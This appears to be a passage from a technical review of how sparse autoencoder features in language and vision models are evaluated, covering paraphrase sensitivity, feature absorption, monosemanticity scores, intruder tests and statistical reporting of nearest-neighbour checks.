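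The same reasoning applies to wording, because the language model is prompted to preserve any trait that all the examples share. One feature in the paper's appendix was active on the word "resource" in computer code and technical questions, and the new texts printed for it all contain "resource" too. A feature that responds only to a word can therefore have a sensitivity of 1. High sensitivity is evidence that a feature is conceptual only if the new texts change the wording, though low sensitivity is still evidence that the feature does not cover what its examples have in common.

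Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases for this reason in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on its paraphrase. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, features active on at least half of all inputs had a sensitivity of 0.96 to 1.00. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs had a sensitivity of only 0.59 to 0.65 in the SAEs they used to study scaling.

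The high score for common features means little, since a feature active on 95% of inputs would stay active about 95% of the time even if the researchers replaced the text with an unrelated one. In the same paper, the researchers added a training term that keeps features active on paraphrases, and the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.47 to 0.56 in a fresh set of texts. Across the active set, the share of features that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%. But more features also stayed active on a paraphrase of a different text, and the gap hardly changed (23.8 points before, 24.8 after). Most of the improvement therefore came from features staying active more often whether or not the paraphrase matched the original text.

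### Larger SAEs miss more

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. They found the same decline in seven types of SAE with 4,000 to 65,000 features, trained on two language models. It also affected Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to cope better with increasing size. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features were active.

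These averages leave out many features. A feature was included only if it was active often enough to supply 15 excerpts and at least 90% of its shortened excerpts activated it again. These requirements excluded 51% of the features examined in the narrowest SAEs and 79% in the widest, which have a million features. The included features are probably simpler than the rest, because they need little context to activate.

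At a fixed width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths, each with three values of k, the number of features that can be active per token. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.65 to 0.50, while width made almost no difference.

The two studies used different SAEs, used different kinds of text and counted different features. In an SAE with 12,288 features, the average feature is active on at most 0.26% of inputs when k is 32, and at most 1.04% when k is 128. The band that Huang and colleagues call rare starts at 0.5%. Raising k therefore brings in features that were previously too rare to count, and these may be less reliable. The results don't settle whether a given feature becomes less sensitive as k grows.

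Their explanation for individual misses is more convincing. If a feature only just makes the top k, a slight change in wording can push it out. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were no longer active in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. With k set to 128, one feature fell from 128th to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

Losing a feature that was barely active changes the code very little, but it lowers sensitivity as much as losing a strongly active one. Researchers who report misses should therefore also report how active the feature was on the original text.

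### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also miss a text well away from a cutoff, because a larger SAE may divide one concept among several narrower features, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, where one feature was active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Neither feature covers both forms of the letter, but each has a clear description, and someone who finds both can use them together.

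To detect splitting, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise a letter from the most useful feature, then from the two most useful, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the gaps follow no obvious rule. It happens when one feature implies another, as "surgeon" implies "medical person". Let p be the direction for medical people and c the direction for surgeons in particular, at right angles and both of length 1. A text about a nurse has the activation p, and one about a surgeon has p + c. There are two ways to encode the surgeon:

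| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions p and c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Directions p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. An ordinary encoder can produce the second by scoring the first feature as the activation's inner product with p − c, which is 1 for the nurse and 0 for the surgeon. The "medical people" feature then activates for every medical person except surgeons, and the "surgeon" feature also encodes that a surgeon is a medical person.

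Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE learned to switch off its feature for the common one whenever the rarer one was present.

They then found absorption in real SAEs by testing for the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every token. One Gemma Scope feature looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the letter S as the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter,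 but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of its direction that pointed towards S.

Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, which fits the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in them. Allowing more features to be active has a drawback too, because first-letter features tended to have low precision and high recall in the least sparse SAEs, and high precision and low recall in the sparsest.

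Absorption also affects nearest neighbours. The codes for "The nurse was late" and "The surgeon was late" would share no feature for medicine, even though both activations contain p.

### How well absorption rates measure misses

Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to find the tokens whose first letter the language model represented clearly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which all the letter's main features are inactive and a single other feature supplies the letter. They tested the last condition by switching features off. They expected the rate to underestimate absorption, since it ignores cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features supply the letter together. The rate also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has already copied the letter to a later token.

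*SAEBench* extended the measure to all layers and to partial absorption. Its version adds up how much each feature contributes in the letter's direction, without testing whether the model uses the contribution. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak compared this version with the original, which switches features off, on a different property, whether a word has a capital letter. The *SAEBench* version gave an absorption rate of 12% on 130 tokens, against 3% for random directions. The original detected no absorption in 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B. It did detect absorption for first letters at the same layer of the larger model, so the test was working. The effect is small and the comparison covers only one property and one family of SAEs, but it is a reason to doubt small absorption rates on properties other than spelling.

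*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed met the definition of absorption. Some SAEs had no feature for the letter, and sometimes the language model itself represented the letter weakly, which is how the paper explains two groups of Indonesian verbs in which only 7 of 327 misses were absorption. The absorbing features often did not fit the theory either, since about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the letter. One of these features responded to "st" anywhere in a word, including in "isStatic".

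A feature can have a low absorption rate and still miss most of what it should recognise. Researchers still know little about absorption in features that represent meanings. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures absorption with first letters, as Chanin and colleagues did, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a test on families of concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench and found that SAEs scored worse on two of them the longer they trained. The audit left out the absorption measure because that measure diagnoses one fault rather than overall quality.

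### Reasoning features and their cue words

Ma and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate a meaning from its usual wording, in their work on reasoning features. They inserted the cue words of 100 candidate features into ordinary text, typically adding three tokens to a passage of 64. They then compared 500 such passages with 500 that had no insertions, and measured the rise in activation in standard deviations. They counted a rise of at least 0.8 as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. The table shows how many candidates fell into each group when the reasoning texts were solutions to hard mathematics problems.

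| Model | Layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% includes small effects. The share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66% in the main experiments, and was below 10% in the two Gemma 2 models. The researchers tried eight ways of inserting the cues and kept the strongest result for each feature, which favours finding an effect. With 500 passages in each group, though, chance would rarely produce even a small one. More seriously, they compared passages containing the cues only with passages where nothing was inserted. Inserting unrelated words would show how much of the rise comes from disrupting the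 text.

The activation results are more mixed. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with cue words added and 558 on reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. A few cue words raised the mean nearly as much as real reasoning did, but raised the median less than half as much. The candidates were also far from specific to reasoning, since their mean on ordinary text was already three quarters of their mean on reasoning.

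For candidate features that did not respond to inserted cues, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write texts to try to show that it was not detecting reasoning. Some texts had the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but removed the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation reached half of its maximum on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

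One candidate feature activated strongly on a solution that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was inactive on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction in an impersonal style, but strongly active on a description of someone who "first comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee beans. Gemini concluded that the feature detected a first-person template with words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly".

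None of the candidates, including 117 from three additional models, qualified as a reasoning feature. The researchers also repeated the selection with general questions instead of mathematics, and only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were selected again. If the candidates were features for reasoning itself, more of them should have appeared on both lists, although the two kinds of text may call for different reasoning.

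Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in activation between reasoning and other text suggests a hypothesis to test but is not evidence of a reasoning feature. They do not rule out that SAEs contain information about reasoning, which could be spread over many features or mixed with cues in one. Wang and colleagues' backtracking feature, from an SAE that encodes whole passages, still detected most examples without the cue words, so the result may also depend on what the SAE encodes.

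### When a feature is right not to activate

These tests assume that the rewritten text still has the property the feature represents. If it doesn't, the feature should stay inactive, and counting that as a miss is a mistake.

The sticker problem shows how easily this can happen. In the original, someone works out what to do and then does it, while the paraphrase explains the method directly. The arithmetic is the same, but a feature for deciding on a next step could correctly be active only on the original. Several of the texts that were supposed to contain no reasoning are instructions, such as how to cross a mountain pass safely, and planning a route is arguably a form of reasoning. Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the feature, so the verdict depends on what it classifies as reasoning.

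Texts from language models also tend to differ from human ones in style. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAE features can pick up long-winded introductions, repetition and excessive use of synonyms in generated texts. A feature that tracks plain, informal writing could miss a generated text because of its style alone. Even punctuation can matter. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones fairly well, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

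The human check by Tian and colleagues answers part of this objection. If annotators can't tell the missed texts from real examples, the texts have probably kept the property that the label describes. But few people would notice a space at the end of a text. If a feature labelled as a concept misses a text because of that space, it has still failed, because a feature for watermelons should not depend on a trailing space. The same miss by an unlabelled feature may only mean that the feature represents something else. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that some rare features may represent the details of wording that a paraphrase changes.

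A researcher can separate these explanations by having the same language model write a second version that keeps the cue words. If the feature is inactive on that version too, the model's style or formatting is a likely cause. If it is active on that version but not on the one without the cue words, it probably depends on those words. Passages by human authors that express the same idea in other words would be a further check, though they are harder to find.

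A paraphrase test depends on the feature's label as well as the text. Another candidate feature was active when someone announced a next step, such as deciding to divide four bananas between two friends. Gemini rejected it because it also responded to people announcing physical tasks. That is a good reason to reject the label "reasoning", but the feature might still represent the concept of announcing what one is about to do, which people can express in many ways. To test this, the paraphrases would have to keep the announcement and change only words such as "I need to", for example by writing "my next job is to share out the bananas".

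## Scoring how alike a feature's strongest examples are

Testing a feature with paraphrases requires new texts, and someone has to judge whether each one kept the right property. It is easier to take the examples that already activate the feature and measure how alike they are. Researchers do this either by averaging the similarity between examples or by asking a judge to find the one that doesn't belong. They can score thousands of features this way, but unlike sensitivity, these scores don't account for the texts a feature misses.

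### Averaging the similarity between images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score for SAEs trained on image models. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. To score a feature, they run a large set of images through the model and the SAE, and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image model, the judge, turns each image into a vector. If a_n is the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the judge's vectors for images n and m, the score is

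MS = Σ_n≠m a_n a_m s_nm / Σ_n≠m a_n a_m

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the feature responds to both. Weak activations count for little, so there is no need to choose how many top images to include.

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs. The version above divides by the sum of the weights instead, which matches the paper's description of a weighted average and its reported scores of up to 1.00. If the divisor were the number of pairs, a feature active on few images would always score close to zero.

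Suppose a feature is active on only three images in a large collection: a bowl of strawberries (1.0), a strawberry plant (0.8) and a red car (0.5).

| Pair | Weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl and plant | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bowl and car | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plant and car | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The weighted similarities add up to 0.95 and the weights to 1.7, so the score is 0.56. If the activation on the car were only 0.1, the score would rise to 0.78.

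Pach and colleagues trained SAEs with about 20 active features per image on CLIP, and scored them on photographs from ImageNet. The table shows average scores for the last layer, using two judge models: DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions, and a smaller version of CLIP.

| Units scored | DINOv2 as judge | CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| BatchTopK SAE, as many features as neurons | 0.12 | 0.59 |
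| BatchTopK SAE, 4 times as many | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| BatchTopK SAE, 64 times as many | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka SAE, 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The SAEs scored higher than the original neurons even when they had no more features than there were neurons, so sparsity itself seems to help. About 90% of the features in a Matryoshka SAE of the same width scored higher than the neurons.

However, the neurons were bound to score low. A neuron activates at least slightly on almost every image, so the weights are spread over the whole collection and the score is close to the similarity of two random photographs. That would also explain why the neurons' scores hardly differed, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002 under DINOv2. A neuron's strongest images could be very alike without affecting its score. The results still show that SAE features select images that are more alike than random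 ones.

The highest scores should also be interpreted cautiously. In the widest SAEs, the best feature reached 1.00, but the worst fell to about −0.1. Wide SAEs have many rare features, and if a feature is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-identical photographs would be enough for a perfect score.

The score also favours narrow concepts. A feature for koalas will score higher than an equally good feature for animals, because photographs of koalas look more alike. Pach and colleagues' results on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, are consistent with this. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few features have to reconstruct the image on their own and later groups add detail. The first three features averaged 0.06 and the last group 0.24. A low score can therefore mean that a feature mixes unrelated things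 or that it represents something broad.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two features or neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority decided.

| Difference in score (DINOv2) | People agreed with the score |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | 56% |
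| 0.1 to 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 81% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 93% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100% |

People agreed with the score 81% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing, but the researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences. Feature scores in one of these SAEs have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so two random features would typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score only about two thirds of the time. The score is therefore good at separating very consistent features from very mixed ones, but much less reliable for choosing between ordinary features. People were judging similarity, so their agreement does not establish that the images share a concept.

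### How the judge affects the score

The first results table gives two scores for the same features, one computed with DINOv2 and one with CLIP. Under DINOv2, the average feature of the BatchTopK SAE with four times as many features scored 14 times as high as the average neuron, but only 1.3 times as high under CLIP.

Most of this difference comes from the similarity each judge assigns to two random images. If a second judge gave a similarity of 0.5 + 0.5s wherever the first gave s, the strawberry feature's score would rise from 0.56 to 0.78. Almost removing the car raised the score by the same amount, but here the feature has not changed.

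One remedy is to subtract the score of random pairs and divide by the room left above it:

(MS − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With the neurons' scores as the baseline, the SAE scores 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.25 with CLIP, which are much closer together. The choice of model affects rankings less, because a uniform shift in scores doesn't change the order of the features. DINOv2 and CLIP also matched the human choices at similar rates. But one model's similarity scores can depend more on objects and another's on backgrounds, and rescaling doesn't correct for that.

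Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between two images from a smaller set of ImageNet photographs was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. When they used each model in turn to compute MonoSemanticity scores, the scores rose in the same order. An SAE could therefore appear more monosemantic just because its developers used CLIP to score it.

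### Letting the SAE judge itself

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative doesn't use an outside judge. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average in training. They then take pairs of images on which the feature is active, compute the Jaccard overlap between the two images' sets of active features, and average the results.

They call the result the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features. The idea is that a feature for bird wings will usually be active alongside features for beaks and feathers, whereas a feature that mixes unrelated things will be active alongside different features each time.

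They tested this on 54 SAEs, 18 for each of the three image models. The new score agreed well with the MonoSemanticity score for the SAEs trained on DINOv3, where the correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18. For those trained on CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In one case, the MonoSemanticity score ranked a DINOv3 feature that responded to animals, textures, boats and food above one that responded to islands and musical instruments, but the new score reversed their order.

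They also tested whether SAEs with higher scores were easier to edit. They trained a classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from the codes, removed the features it relied on most for one kind, and measured how much accuracy on that kind fell. The table shows how strongly the fall from removing four features correlated with each score across the 18 SAEs for each model.

| SAEs trained on | Overlap of active sets | MonoSemanticity score |
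|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The new score did better only for CLIP, where the judge's high baseline is the biggest problem. Differences of this size are uncertain because there were 18 SAEs per model.

Some of the correlation may also come from the number of active features. Any two images in the comparison share at least the feature under test, so their overlap is at least 1/19, or about 0.05, if each image has 10 active features, but the minimum is only 0.008 if each has 64. The difference is large relative to the average overlap in one SAE, which was 0.084. TopK SAEs with 10 active features scored higher than those with more, and removing one or two features also tended to do more damage in SAEs with few active features. Having fewer active features could explain both results, even if those features are no more coherent.

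A deeper problem is that the score depends on what the codes treat as similar. In the earlier example, "The doctor was late" overlapped more with "The doctor was paid" than with its own paraphrase about a surgeon. The feature for the word "doctor", active on the first pair, therefore scores 0.6. The delay feature, active on the second pair, scores 0.33, and the feature for medical people, active on all three sentences, averages 0.36. The word feature scores highest because texts that share one word tend to share others. The score is in effect a neighbour check on the items that activate one feature, and wording can distort it in the same way.

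### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, a judge sees several examples that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. The score is the share of correct answers, which replaces the measure of similarity.

The design comes from research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in documents. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues gave people the main words of a topic plus one word that didn't belong. In a list like "nurse, ward, patient, violin, surgeon", "violin" is easy to spot because the other words form a clear topic. If the topic's words are unrelated, people can only guess. Other researchers later used the same task for sparse representations of words.

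Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder test to SAE features because it needs no written label. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each trial has four texts that activate the feature and an intruder that activates other features but not this one, all 32 tokens long. They highlight the activating tokens, and some random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone doesn't reveal which text is the intruder. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

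The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores for single features are rough because each is based on about 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points.

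Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.83 with these human scores, though the model generally did somewhat worse than people at the task. Three other strong models reached 0.76 to 0.80, but the small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52 and found just 27% of the intruders. The scores of two people who judged the same 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. A strong language model therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for a person on this task.

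Paulo and Belrose also ran trials in which all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four texts had the strongest activations and the fifth had the weakest, a language model picked out the fifth 51% of the time. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, that figure should have been close to the 20% expected from guessing. So even when a feature's top examples form a clear group, the texts that activate it weakly often look different.

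### Replacing the language model with embeddings

Running a strong language model on every trial is slow, so Paulo and Belrose also designed a score that uses text embeddings. They take one activating text q, compute its cosine similarity to N other activating texts e⁺ and to N non-activating texts e⁻, and subtract:

Δ⁺ = (1/N) (Σ_i cos(q, e⁺_i) − Σ_i cos(q, e⁻_i))

They do the reverse for a non-activating text. They then compute how well the differences from many such comparisons separate activating from non-activating texts, with 0.5 being chance.

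Subtracting the second sum removes much of the baseline problem. If the embedding model raises every similarity by 0.3, both averages rise by 0.3 and Δ⁺ stays the same, but the MonoSemanticity score rises.

The scores depend heavily on the embedding model. With an ordinary one, they correlated at only 0.42 with human intruder scores. The researchers suspected that the model was not using the highlighting properly, so they trained it further on activating and non-activating texts for about 300 features of another network. The correlation rose to 0.78, about as good as the 0.75 they report for a language model judge in the same comparison. However, they had chosen training features that already scored well with automatic labels, so the embedding model learned what counts as alike from features that were easy to describe. If single-word features are easier to describe, the model may have learned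 to give them higher scores.

### An intruder test on search passages

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, ran a version of the test on SAEs for SimLM, a search model that represents each passage with one vector. They trained the SAEs on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a large collection for testing search systems. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated it most strongly and one random passage that did not activate it. Guessing which passage was the random one would be right 10% of the time.

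| Units tested | Intruder found |
|---|---|
| SAE with 32 active features | 85.9% |
| SAE with 48 | 82.9% |
| SAE with 64 | 80.8% |
| SAE with 128 | 76.4% |
| Original dimensions of SimLM | 46% |

These figures are not comparable with the 64% in the other study. Park and colleagues used only the strongest activations, which are easier to judge, and gave the judge nine examples of the pattern instead of four.

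An SAE that does better on the intruder test does not necessarily give better neighbours. When Park and colleagues ranked passages by their SAE codes, the SAE with 32 active features, whose features were the most consistent, had an MRR@10 of 0.343, while the one with 128 had 0.368. The SAE with 128 also did better on the 988 queries for which BM25 had failed to place the right passage in its first 1,000 results (0.143 against 0.124).

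### Comparison with human annotations

None of these scores uses an independent record of which concepts are present. Klotz and colleagues had one because people had labelled their images. The labels covered 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, in a collection of bird photographs, and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues found the feature whose active images best matched, by F1, the images people had marked with that attribute. Since an SAE may split a concept among several features, they also built small groups. They started with the best single feature, repeatedly added the one that best covered the remaining marked images, and stopped when F1 no longer improved. Suppose people marked a horse in images 1 to 6, one feature is active on images 1 to 4, and another is active on images 5 to 7. The first feature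 alone has an F1 of 0.80, and the two together have an F1 of 0.92.

They then tested which scores could distinguish trained SAEs from two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. The match with human annotations was clearly lower in both controls, but the average MonoSemanticity score hardly changed on either collection. CKNNA, which measures how well codes preserve neighbourhoods, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

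This is a poor result for the MonoSemanticity score. However, Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, and the comparison averages it over whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts whether a particular feature matches an annotation. Random directions also pick out clusters of similar items, as they did in BERT, which may partly explain the untrained SAE's result. The random activations are harder to explain, since they should do no better than random pairs of images. A judge with a high baseline could make the difference look small. Klotz and colleagues did not include intruder tests, so we still know only that people and language models agree on those tests about which examples look alike.

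### Changing one thing in an image

A feature can match an annotation because it responds to something that usually appears alongside the annotated attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute. They changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checking for failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

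For each edit, they checked whether at least one of the features matched to the attribute was active before and after. Let Δ_add be the average change for attributes they added and Δ_rem the average change for those they removed. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

If the features for "spotted" switched on in 60% of edits, those for "plain" switched off in 50%, and none changed in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. The maximum is 1 for the scenes, where the edits only removed objects. Both controls scored close to zero, and trained SAEs scored clearly higher.

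Features matched to attributes that the edit was supposed to leave alone still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Imperfect edits may explain some of this switching, but the rate for birds is high enough that a response to the right edit does not by itself show that a feature is specific.

SAEs that matched the annotations better did not always respond better to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs tested on scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero or negative, depending on how the researchers matched features to labels.

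For example, the feature that best matched "sports ball" had tennis scenes as its four strongest images, but one of them had no visible ball. The images are very alike, so the feature would probably get a high similarity score, and a judge would easily spot a kitchen scene placed among them. The feature seems to represent tennis rather than sports balls, and removing the ball from a picture would be a good way to test this.

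### Examples that are alike because they share a word

In text, a shared word can have the same effect as the tennis court. Park and colleagues had a language model describe the features of the SAE that did best on their intruder test. One description was "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", and others concerned the word "host" in unrelated fields and "Blood" in various encyclopedic contexts. If these descriptions are right, the features track words regardless of meaning.

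Such features should do very well on the test. Suppose "fall" appears in 1% of passages. If all nine activating passages contain the word, a random intruder will lack it 99% of the time, and a judge who only compares words will find the intruder almost every time. Highlighting makes the intruder even easier to find. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the judge of a feature for one word would see four texts with the same word highlighted and a fifth with something else highlighted.

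*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how far such matching can go in a model of proteins, where amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, take the place of words. A language model sees five stretches of protein with certain amino acids marked and has to find the one that does not belong to the feature. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On trials without a cue that had helped the language model, it was beaten by the best of several simple rules based only on which amino acids appeared, which scored 37%. The lead is small, and choosing the best of several rules favours the rules, but the language model's score gives little reason to think it had recognised anything more than the amino acids.

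The same experiment had two other sources of error. In 5.8% of trials, the feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder. This happened mostly with features that are active very often. The language model was also right more often when the intruder came last (40%) than when it came first (28%).

A text version of this comparison would use a rule that picks the example sharing the fewest words with the others. If the rule found intruders as often as the judge did, the score would be evidence only of consistency. Researchers could choose examples that make the test harder to pass by matching words. For a feature that supposedly represents medical people, one trial could use activating texts that mention a surgeon, a midwife, a nurse and a paediatrician, with no important word in common. Another could place the intruder "They tried to doctor the accounts" among sentences about doctors.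 A researcher could not build either trial for a feature that tracks the word "doctor", because every activating text contains the word and every text with the word activates the feature.

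## How to report a nearest-neighbour check

Suppose a paper reports that an SAE found a neighbour with the right meaning for 60% of queries. The result may be that high because the codes capture meaning, because the pool contained near-copies of the queries, or because the researchers tried several values of k and kept the best. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the paper describes how the researchers ran the check.

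There is no agreed standard for reporting a nearest-neighbour check. Paulo and Belrose, who designed the intruder test for SAE features, see only weak consensus even on which benchmarks to use for measuring SAE interpretability in general. In the table below, "established" marks items that studies of SAEs or search systems commonly report. "Recommended" marks items that follow from the evidence in earlier sections but are missing from many studies.

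| What to report | Error it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model, layer, and the SAE's type, width and number of active features | Treating a result from one SAE as true of all | Established |
| Corpus and pool size | Mistaking an easy search for a good code | Established |
| Method of removing duplicates | Counting copies as shared meaning | Recommended |
| Pooling and similarity formula | Crediting or blaming the SAE for an effect of the formula | Established |
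| k, with results at several values | Picking the most flattering k afterwards | Established in search research |
| Relevance rule, and when the researcher fixed it | Finding a pattern first and then calling it the target | Recommended |
| Method of sampling queries and features | Presenting the best examples as typical | Recommended |
| Chance, lexical and dense baselines | Crediting the SAE for what the pool, the words or the language model supplied | Established in search research |
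| Random-SAE baseline | Crediting training for what random directions can do | Recommended |
| Failures as well as successes | Hiding a systematic gap | Recommended |
| Confidence interval | Reading chance variation as a finding | Established in statistics, often missing here |
| Blinding of judges and their agreement | Letting expectations decide what counts as similar | Established for human ratings |
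| Results from several training seeds | Mistaking an accident of one training run for a general result | Recommended |
| Exact claim, about whole codes or single features | Inferring conceptual features from good neighbours | Recommended |

Researchers sometimes skip even the established items. Bolik and colleagues, for example, gave no baseline for their groups of snippets.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. For example, Karne's headline overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases came from the best layer and was well above the average. Researchers who look for the best layer should choose it using one set of queries and report the result on another, or at least say how many layers they tried.

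The simplest way to avoid cherry-picking queries is to list every eligible item and draw from the list at random, before computing any neighbours. The same applies to features, but a report should also say which features were eligible, because "100 random features" is ambiguous otherwise. For example, Tian and colleagues' requirements excluded more than half of the features they examined.

A success rate also doesn't show why failures happen. If most failures involve a candidate that repeats the query's words, the codes depend on wording, but if the failures have many causes, the problem may be noise. Printing ten random failures beside ten random successes takes little space and lets readers look for the cause themselves.

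Finally, the claim has to match the test. A neighbour check compares whole codes, so it can support a claim like "Codes from this SAE find paraphrases in this pool more often than word matching does". A claim about a single feature, like "This feature represents medical people", needs separate tests of that feature.

### Thirty successes out of fifty

Suppose each of 50 random queries has one correct paraphrase in the pool, and the search places it in the top five for 30 of them. Recall@5 is 60%, but another 50 queries would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval estimates how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. For an observed rate p from n queries, it is

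(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives 0.593 ± 0.131, or 46% to 72%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new queries, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here (46% to 74%), but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 50 queries succeeded, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no failure were possible. The Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

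So 30 successes out of 50 could come from an SAE that fails on slightly more than half of all such queries. With 120 successes out of 200, the interval would narrow to 53% to 67%. The interval accounts only for chance in which queries the researcher drew, not for a poor relevance rule, an unrepresentative corpus or a different training run.

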